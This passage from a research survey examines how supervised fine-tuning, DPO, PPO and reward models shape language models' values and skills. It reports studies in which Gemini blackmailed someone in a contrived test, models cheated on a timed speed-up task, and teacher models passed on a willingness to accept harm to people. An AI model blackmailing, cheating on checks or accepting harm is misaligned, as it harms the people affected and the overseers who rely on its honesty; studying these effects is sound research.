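Ordinary preference pairs may also change a model's stances without contrasting them. UltraFeedback's ratings reward answers for being helpful and following instructions. A model trained on WildChat that often refuses to discuss climate change could learn from pairs on other subjects to favour full answers over refusals. It would then become less neutral on climate change, even though no pair favoured a particular view on it.

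### Problems with the comparison of algorithms

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT, that DPO strengthens stances the model already favours but only partly reverses others, and that SimPO has modest effects. The table below shows averages over all 11 topics, calculated from the results for each topic in their appendix. Each figure is the rise in the stance that the constructed data favoured.

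| SFT model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca models | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca models | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The claim about DPO holds for Qwen but not for Llama trained on WildChat, where DPO moved the model towards opposition slightly more than towards support. The main text reports that support for immigration rose by 0.46, but the appendix shows that the share of *opposing* answers rose by 0.46, while support fell by 0.06. DPO can clearly reverse a stance. On abortion, opposition rose by 0.90, so nearly all the model's answers must have opposed it by the end.

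PPO preserved values only in the models trained on WildChat. After SFT on Alpaca, it raised opposition by 0.36 on average and by 0.54 on economic and social policy, more than DPO did. However, the appendix lists the same shifts for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca, to the second decimal on every topic. Two different models would not produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model the figures describe. PPO learns from the model's own answers, so it may have had more opinionated answers to learn from in the Alpaca models, which often take a side, than in the WildChat models, which often refuse.

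The researchers credit PPO's stability to the KL penalty, but they set $\beta$ to only 0.05. In the two-answer example in the first section, even $\beta = 0.1$ was low enough for a modest reward to outweigh the reference model. The learning rate may be a better explanation. It was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO, in line with recommendations from earlier work, so PPO and SimPO may have stopped well short of what their objectives favoured. For SimPO, the researchers argue that training stops changing the model once the margin is large enough, but they also found that changing the margin made little difference, which counts against this explanation.

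Their account of $\beta$ in DPO also appears to be backwards. They write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, but the formula for the optimum shows that it lets the model move further away, as in PPO. They report an experiment that agrees with their version, but this could be because the run was short. The initial slope of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ moves the model more at first, and longer training might reverse the result.

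### The same opinions in every stage

*Value Drifts* compares SFT and preference optimisation on different data, so it can't show which method has more influence when the data express the same opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to a fair comparison. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which the share of answers matching one group rose from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps.

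For each model, they counted the answers that matched each group's majority, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and calculated an agreement score:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

After SFT on the 11 sets, versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored from 0.00 to 0.99 for agreement with Democrats. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. The researchers then trained each version again, using a different method or mix of opinions.

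A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version back to about 0.5, however one-sided it had been. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and it brought strongly partisan models back to the middle only when the other side had a clear majority in the data. GRPO, which scores a model's own answers against each other, could not bring some models back to 0.5 with any mix of data.

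The objectives explain why SFT and DPO differ. If half the example answers to a question take each side, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer half the time, wherever it started. DPO compares the new model with the reference model. Suppose a share $q$ of the pairs for one question prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. The DPO loss is then lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

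When $q = 0.5$, the last factor is 1 and the best policy keeps the reference model's odds, so a model that starts by giving A 1% of the time will still do so. If 60% of the pairs prefer A and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that started at 1% will then give A 37% of the time, and one that started at 50% will give it 98% of the time.

The second case also shows that a small majority in the data can become near unanimity in the model. Liu and colleagues found this amplification with every method on questions the training data covered, even though each model was trained on several wordings of a question. It was strongest after SFT and in sequences that ended with DPO. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed much closer to the mix of opinions in the data.

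The first stage could still matter after a later one had changed the preference. The researchers tried several ways of making the models switch answers, including Override, which does not change the model's parameters. Override flipped 2% of the answers of models that had favoured the Republican side after both stages, compared with 10% for models that had been neutral after the first. However, these were answers to survey questions with a few fixed options, and a model's views may be easier to change when it writes freely.

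### Gemini with and without its later training

The experiments described so far used small models and public datasets. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, describes a test on two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The company's interpretability team gave the pretrained version of each model only Gemini's SFT, then compared it with the production version, which had also been through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

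The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- **Ethical conflicts:** In a benchmark called ODCV, a model with access to tools is under pressure to perform well and faces an ethical conflict. Other prompts posed dilemmas, and a grader judged whether the model made the wrong choice and whether it suspected a test.
- **Refusals:** The team measured how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.
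- **Cheating:** The models had to speed up a program that a fixed script would time, and a grader checked whether they cheated.
- **Ordinary use:** Graders looked for unwanted behaviour in answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users, though the team warns that many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

The post reports the results with 95% confidence intervals and calls the two kinds of model "remarkably similar" across the tests, which the team had not expected. They concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene on Gemini's safety and behaviour, but warned against applying the result to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

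The title credits SFT, but the experiment shows only the combined effect of pretraining and SFT. One reader pointed out that it didn't test the pretrained models alone, so it can't separate the two. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may just be weak, in which case the similarity reflects how one company used the later stages rather than how much those stages can change a model. A third asked whether the SFT data and settings were exactly those used at the start of production training.

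In Olmo 3 7B, the later stages had more effect. SFT raised the priority the model gave to safety, and DPO then lowered it. Vo and colleagues found that DPO also added to the model's arbitrary biases. Both results concern typical preference data, so the Gemini result doesn't show that training after SFT generally has little effect.

The same Google DeepMind team later tried to give Gemini 3 Flash good traits on purpose. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* compared SFT on synthetic conversations with a form of DPO. For each prompt, the DPO data deliberately created a value gap by pairing an answer that showed the trait with one that did not. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers less likely without making the good ones more likely. A bounded version was sometimes slightly better than SFT, but not consistently, and it was harder to keep stable. The team decided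 it was not worth using. At least for traits that developers can show in an example answer, adding a rejected answer seems to help little.

In SFT, a model may learn more from the examples than the team intended. To teach the model when to act by itself, the team wrote examples in which it asks for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but together they made the model ask for clarification far too often, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

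### Filtering out bad answers

If SFT gives a model a bad trait, a developer might try to remove the examples that show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, the next update after the comparison of Gemini models, Google DeepMind reports that such filtering often works surprisingly badly. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

- **Negative emotion:** The model expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong.
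- **Date confusion:** Asked to summarise documents from 2026, the model doubted that it really was 2026.
- **Blackmail:** The model blackmailed someone in a contrived test scenario.

To find where the traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, a model without these traits. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to these prompts. One set was the original answers from Olmo's data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and another came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the model learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it learned from the original ones. When Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote the answers, the model's scores for these traits also moved toward that teacher's scores.

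Part of the data was enough to produce this difference. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these and Olmo's for the rest caused date confusion, while doing the reverse removed it. Swapping the answers to 540 prompts on which one of the models had played a role had the same effect on blackmail. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails people in the test because it tends to treat the scenario as role-play.

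Removing those prompts from the Gemini data, as a filter would, had almost no effect on either trait. Replacing an answer gives the model an example of different behaviour, but if the answer is only deleted, the model generalises from the remaining Gemini answers. Something in those answers was apparently enough to produce both traits.

The researchers considered seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The table shows how their results bear on each.

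| Possible reason | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data by a model with the same initial parameters | Unlikely, since Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro had different initial parameters |
| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini character it learned about in pretraining | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
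| The remaining answers suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
| The SFT prompts don't cover the behaviour, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, even with good answers | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, since different answers removed them |

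Negative emotion behaved differently from the other traits. It fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, but it hardly depended on which model had written the answers. The pretrained model also seemed to matter, because Gemini still showed more negative emotion than Olmo when both learned from Olmo's data.

These results are preliminary. Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity. That doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Flash stopped blackmailing after training on Olmo's answers, since it still noticed the opportunity nearly as often as before.

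### What a model inherits from its teacher

People wrote many of LIMA's example answers, but other models wrote the answers in every SFT dataset that Bhatia and colleagues and the Gemini filtering experiments used. This changes what it means for SFT to set a model's values. If a teacher model $\pi_T$ writes the answers, the average SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}[-\log \pi(y \mid x)] = H(\pi_T) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi),$$

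where $H(\pi_T)$, the entropy of the teacher's answers, does not depend on the student. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives the same answers as the teacher with the same probabilities. If developers trained the teacher with preference optimisation, the reward they used has already shaped those probabilities. The student's SFT data then contain the effects of that reward, even if the student never goes through preference optimisation itself. Real students copy their teachers imperfectly, and developers often select the best answers. But a test that removes the student's own preference optimisation will leave these effects in place and attribute them to SFT.

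The refusals in WildChat are a likely example. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, and Llama learned GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse from data that people use mainly to teach models to follow instructions. If so, the finding that SFT sets values may partly reflect preference training in an earlier model.

A teacher model can pass on a trait to models trained on its answers, even when the answers seem unrelated to the trait. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, making one more willing to accept harm to people and the other less. Both versions then answered thousands of ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on only the correct answers, then tested them in scenarios where a manager can reach a goal only by risking harm to people.

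The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model | Teacher avoids harm | Teacher accepts harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 56.3% | 24.9% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Granite 4.1 8B, fine-tuned | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |

Most of the difference between the teachers therefore carried over to their students. The two groups of students did not differ consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests, so the effect was specific to this kind of decision. It was also weaker when the teachers were based on a Mistral model, and with those teachers it barely appeared in Granite.

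The other teacher would have chosen a different word at about 2% of the tokens in the answers. When Tang and Yen excluded these tokens from training, the difference fell to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite. Many of the tokens were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", so someone reading the answers for signs of bad values would not have noticed them. Liu and colleagues also found that political preferences passed from teachers to students through task data that contained no opinion questions.

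In Tang and Yen's study, later preference optimisation made the student models avoid harm more often, but students whose teacher accepted harm still avoided it less than students whose teacher was the original Qwen model. If a developer uses the current model to generate SFT answers for the next one, changing the preference data may therefore have little effect on the current model and a larger effect on the next.

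## How much depends on the preference data and the reward model?

In preference optimisation, a developer can separately change the preference data, the algorithm (such as DPO or PPO) and, for PPO, the reward model and the prompts that the language model responds to during training. Researchers have compared these choices mostly by their effect on benchmark scores, so the evidence mainly shows how they affect a model's skills on average.

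### Changing one part at a time

The most complete comparison comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started with Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained with SFT, and changed one part of preference optimisation at a time. They scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model averaged 56.8.

| Part | What the researchers varied | Effect on the average score |
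|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm | PPO instead of DPO, on five datasets | 0.7 higher on average |
| Reward model | Two sizes and two training sets, with PPO | From 61.6 to 62.8 |
| Prompts | More mathematics and code, with PPO | 0.3 to 0.7 lower |

Ivison and colleagues therefore rank the preference data first, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts.

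The amount of preference data mattered less than its kind. A model trained on the 9,270 pairs in HelpSteer averaged 58.0, about the same as one trained on the 158,530 pairs in HH-RLHF. Another, trained on 500,000 pairs from the web, averaged 56.9. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which an AI model scored each answer separately for several qualities. Averaging these scores to decide which answer was better gave 61.0, while using UltraFeedback's single overall score gave 60.3. This change in labelling had as much effect as switching from DPO to PPO did on average.

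The worst results came from training on 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from different models. The safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers often preferred toxic answers. Without the safety category, the model trained on these data averages 50.2, slightly above the starting model's 49.8, and the range across all 14 datasets shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.5. Preference data still have the largest effect, but much of their lead comes from the safety category.

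### What counts as a change to the reward model?

What a reward model has learned to reward seems to matter about as much as the preference data do, although the ranking can give the impression that the reward model hardly matters. In PPO, the labels in the preference data affect the language model only through the reward model. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with reward models trained on five different datasets, the average scores ranged from 55.9 to 62.2, a spread of 6.3 points. DPO on the same five datasets gave the same spread. Part of the effect under PPO may come from the prompts, which also changed with the dataset.

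The reward model's third place in the ranking is based on a narrow comparison of four reward models, each with either 13 or 70 billion parameters. All four were trained on UltraFeedback, and two were also trained on other datasets. The result therefore shows only that a larger reward model or additional data brought little benefit once the training set already included good data.

How little the prompts matter also depends on the goal. With the larger reward model, using prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, raised the score on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. A general mix of prompts with more mathematics and code didn't raise the overall average. When the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, the mixed prompts lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the model's score of 61.3 before PPO. Ivison and colleagues describe this only as a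 lack of improvement. It may have been a failed run, but changing the prompts, which usually makes little difference, apparently coincided with a larger loss than any gain in that series.

The 11 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, instruction following and safety. The two safety tests measure toxic text and how the model handles requests that are unsafe or only seem so. None of the benchmarks measures political stances, flattery, deception or what a model does when it can use tools. The ranking could differ for those behaviours. The effect of DPO on a model's stances, for instance, depends heavily on how much the preferred and rejected responses differ in the values they express. Nobody has run the full comparison of data, algorithms, reward models and prompts on such behaviours.

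### How much each stage adds

The same experiments also allow a comparison between SFT and preference optimisation. The next table shows results for Llama 2 13B at each stage of the best version of the pipeline.

| Category | Base model | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 53.9 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 72.3 |
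| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | Not reported | 44.2 | 55.8 |

SFT had a larger effect than PPO in every category measured at all three points. PPO added most to truthfulness and instruction following and nothing to factual knowledge. It left safety almost unchanged, as the later stages did in Google DeepMind's test on Gemini. But the Chatbot Arena result shows that preference data can also undo a good part of what SFT achieved, so the best run alone understates how much preference optimisation can affect safety.

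In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), Tülu 3 8B, a successor to Tülu 2 based on Llama 3.1, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks after SFT and 60.3 after DPO. This 6.2-point gain is close to the 6.0 points that the best PPO run added to Tülu 2, although the two studies used different tests. Neither figure includes RLVR.

### Do the answers in a pair have to be good?

Ivison and colleagues found that the quality of the preference labels mattered more than the quality of the answers. When they split UltraFeedback by which models had written the answers, using answers from better models mattered less than scoring each aspect of an answer separately.

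The DPO loss helps explain this, because it depends on the contrast between the two answers. If both answers are mediocre but one checks its arithmetic and the other doesn't, the pair can still teach the model to check its arithmetic. In SFT, the model would copy everything about a mediocre answer, including its mistakes.

The difference between the answers can also mislead the model. Safety preference data made Olmo 3 7B less safe because its own answers were already safer than the preferred ones. A pair of weak answers is therefore most useful when the preferred answer is better in a way that the model's own answers don't already surpass.

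### Better test scores without better training

Developers usually test a reward model by giving it pairs of answers and checking how often it scores the better one higher. RewardBench is a widely used test of this kind. Another method is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to each question and the reward model picks one. The language model's parameters don't change, so this shows how well the reward model chooses, separate from any effects of training.

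Ivison and colleagues ran both tests on their four reward models and then used each model for PPO. "Mixed" means they trained the reward model on several datasets in addition to UltraFeedback.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
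| 70B, mixed | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The 13B reward model trained on mixed data scored almost 19 points higher on RewardBench than the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, but the language model trained with it did slightly worse. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling, but raised the average score after PPO by only 0.6 points. Most of that improvement came from grade-school mathematics.

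*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training. One possible reason is that developers had begun to choose reward models for their RewardBench scores, which would make the test less informative about anything else.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) deliberately made reward models of different accuracy by stopping their training at different points. They did this for three tasks: relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance reward models were between 49% and 69% accurate. They then used the reward models to train T5 models, which are small by current standards, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. In all three tasks, the language models did best with a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

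The evidence for this paradox is rather weak. Three other reward models judged the results, and they were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the most accurate models being tested. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from judging errors. Chen and colleagues attribute the paradox to overfitting, but they measured accuracy on test data, where simple overfitting should have lowered it. They also noticed that the most useful reward models often gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones, although not for factuality. Later work developed that observation into a better explanation.

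### Why the spread of the scores matters

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks the answers. PPO and similar algorithms also depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model gives answers A, B and C to a prompt with equal probability, and A is the best and C the worst. Two reward models rank them correctly, one with scores of 1, 0 and −1 and the other with scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1.

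For simplicity, let the language model have one adjustable number for each answer, with the probabilities following from these numbers. The training signal for an answer $y$, meaning how fast the expected reward rises as its number increases, is then

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the answers that the model currently gives. The average is zero for both reward models. Answer A gets a signal of one third from the wide scores but only one thirtieth from the narrow ones. The table shows the probabilities after a training step that adds each signal to the corresponding number, and at the optimum of preference optimisation with $\beta = 0.5$.

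| Answer | Wide scores, one step | Narrow scores, one step | Wide scores, optimum | Narrow scores, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8% | 34.5% | 86.7% | 40.2% |
| B | 32.1% | 33.3% | 11.7% | 32.9% |
| C | 23.0% | 32.2% | 1.6% | 26.9% |

Both reward models are 100% accurate, but the one with the narrower range of scores has hardly changed the language model after one step. At the optimum, it also leaves the language model much closer to the reference model than the other reward model does.

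Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread by the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model gives:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big].$$

In the example, the variance is 0.67 for the wide scores and 0.0067 for the narrow ones. Razin and colleagues prove that when this variance is low, the expected reward can rise only slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a hundredfold drop in variance makes the minimum about 4.6 times longer. The actual time may increase by more.

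A developer could fix the invented example by multiplying the narrow scores by ten, but this doesn't work in general, because a reward model may separate answers well for some prompts and hardly at all for others. It may also use most of its scoring range on answers that the language model would never write. The researchers put the rewards on a common scale before comparing them, so larger numbers alone do not explain the differences they found.

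The researchers tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with a separate, high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from UltraFeedback and answers written by Pythia. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept the answers in the correct order but brought their scores closer together. The table shows three of these six reward models and the true reward.

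| Reward model | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

Pythia improved much more slowly when trained on the compressed true reward than on less accurate reward models. In the first few passes over the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, however, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

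After one pass, the increase in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, partly because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, training on the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the true reward didn't rise accordingly.

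This also explains why best-of-n sampling can give a different result from PPO. Best-of-n sampling takes the answer with the highest score, however small the margin, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for it, even if the scores are 0.1, 0 and −0.1.

### Matching the reward model to the language model

The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Suppose the language model in the example gives answer C 98% of the time, and A and B 1% each. The wide scores then give answer A a training signal of only 0.02, compared with 0.33 before, because the model rarely produces it. A language model that often gave answer A would learn much faster from the same scores. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained.

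Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. But when they used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO, the scores only roughly identified the weakest reward models, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models.

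Some reward models with high scores still did badly in training when they were built from a different version of Llama than the model being trained. For example, a reward model based on Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 didn't suit a language model from the Tülu line, even though both come from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different range of prompts than PPO used. Malik and colleagues advise developers to repeat a good reward model's training recipe on their own model instead of using the finished reward model. The experiment doesn't show why the mismatch does harm. The reward model may give the other model's answers scores that are too close together, or it may keep preferences from the model it was built on.

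### Training a reward model before it sees preferences

A shared origin does not seem necessary for every kind of reward model. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, developed a method called POLAR. The reward model first learns, without preference labels, to recognise whether two answers come from the same language model. The researchers then fine-tune it on answers that people have ranked. The trained reward model compares a new answer with a reference answer and gives a higher score the better they match.

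They used POLAR to train several language models and compared their average scores on 20 benchmarks. To measure what POLAR's pretraining contributed, they also built reward models without it, and others that lacked both the pretraining and the reference answers. The results are for InternLM3 8B, which averaged 56.5 before this training.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
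|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Without special pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Without special pretraining or reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |

Dou and colleagues report that reward models without the special pretraining still did well on preference tests but were much less useful in training. They still improved the language model by 3.0 and 4.3 points, but the larger one achieved only about two thirds of the full method's gain, and the smaller one about half. The two sizes of the full POLAR model also performed similarly on preference tests, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller one.

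These effects are much larger than the 1.2-point range that Ivison and colleagues found. The reward models that Dou and colleagues tried with Llama 3.1 8B produced averages from 47.7 to 56.3. The reward model therefore matters less than the algorithm only for the versions that Ivison and colleagues compared. A new way of building the reward model can matter nearly as much as the choice among 14 preference datasets did.

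The reference answers complicate the comparison, because they give POLAR information that an ordinary reward model doesn't have during training. But fine-tuning InternLM3 on the same answers brought no improvement, so the extra data alone can't explain the gain. Although the researchers built POLAR from InternLM2.5, it also improved Llama 3.1, which belongs to a different model family, by 9 points. Having a reference answer to compare with may make it less important which model the reward model was built from, though the researchers did not test this directly.

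### When more optimisation makes the model worse

Optimising a language model against a reward model can improve its answers at first but make them worse if it continues too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, the gold score initially rose but eventually fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising.

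Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the one they started with. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d).$$

The researchers estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ from their results. (They write $\beta$ for the second number, but it has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) The first number describes the initial benefit and the second how quickly it wears off. To find the peak, we set the derivative to zero:

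$$\alpha - \beta' \log d - \beta' = 0, \qquad \log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta'} - 1.$$

The gold reward at the peak is $\beta' d^*$. It falls back to its starting value when $d$ reaches $e$ times $d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta' = 0.5$. The gold reward then peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. If a better reward model lowers $\beta'$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to a KL divergence of 20.1, so the language model can move almost three times as far from its starting point before the gold reward begins to fall. In the experiments, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so a larger one helped mainly by lowering $\beta'$.

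The amount of preference data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Above that, adding new comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues got the same gold reward at a given KL divergence with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only kept the language model from moving as far from its starting point, which ending the training earlier would also have done. They caution that this result may depend on their settings, and they left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs.

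Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments of the answers replace the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### How far can more comparisons go?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as picking the best answer from a large collection whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the largest KL divergence allowed, and $p$ the share of answers in the collection that are relevant to a prompt. The improvement in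 true reward then has an upper limit:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can include at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 38%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing the language model to move further doesn't help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best.

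To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on them. The highest true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model with error-free labels. A formula with $\log M$ fitted that case almost as well, while one in which the reward grew in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. The experiments used no human labels, and they relied on best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers, so they didn't test what happens when a language model's parameters change.

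The formula covers the number of comparisons but not what they reward, so it fits well with the Tülu 2 results, where 9,270 carefully labelled pairs were as useful as 158,530 others. A developer who already has a reasonable amount of preference data will probably gain more by improving the labels than by collecting many more of the same kind.

The best time to stop training also depends on which behaviour a developer cares about. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for longer, the model kept improving on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges its answers to general requests, but it got worse at grade-school mathematics and at following precise instructions.

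## Where does a reward model get its own preferences?

Preference labels are only part of what shapes a reward model, because developers usually build it from an existing language model, often one already tuned to follow instructions, with a new output layer. Let $h(x,y)$ be the list of numbers inside the network after it has processed prompt $x$ and answer $y$. In the simplest design, the reward is

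$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y).$$

Only $w$, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, is new. The other parameters, usually billions, come from the language model, and training on preference data then adjusts them.

A reward model can inherit abilities this way. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B judged mathematics better than reward models ten times as large built from Llama 3.1, probably because Qwen is good at mathematics. They also found differences between reward models built from two tuned versions of the same Llama base model, so the effects of post-training carry over as well. Values are harder to test than mathematics, and the studies that try mostly compare popular base models, so their evidence is about average influence.

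### Scoring every possible token

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 replies for each of the six models built from Meta's Llama 3 family and 256,000 for each of the four built from Google's Gemma 2. The method is certain to find the best and worst one-token replies, but it doesn't cover longer ones. A Llama-based model would have to score over 16 billion two-token replies.

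Two reward models from the same developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, scored words quite differently. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that this came from the preference data, where such words often appear in rejected answers.

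They also found signs of pretraining in the scores. All ten models tended to score common English words higher as the "best thing ever". Much of this was because positive words are more common. After they controlled for that, the effect remained in only two models for the "best thing ever", but in eight for the "worst thing ever".

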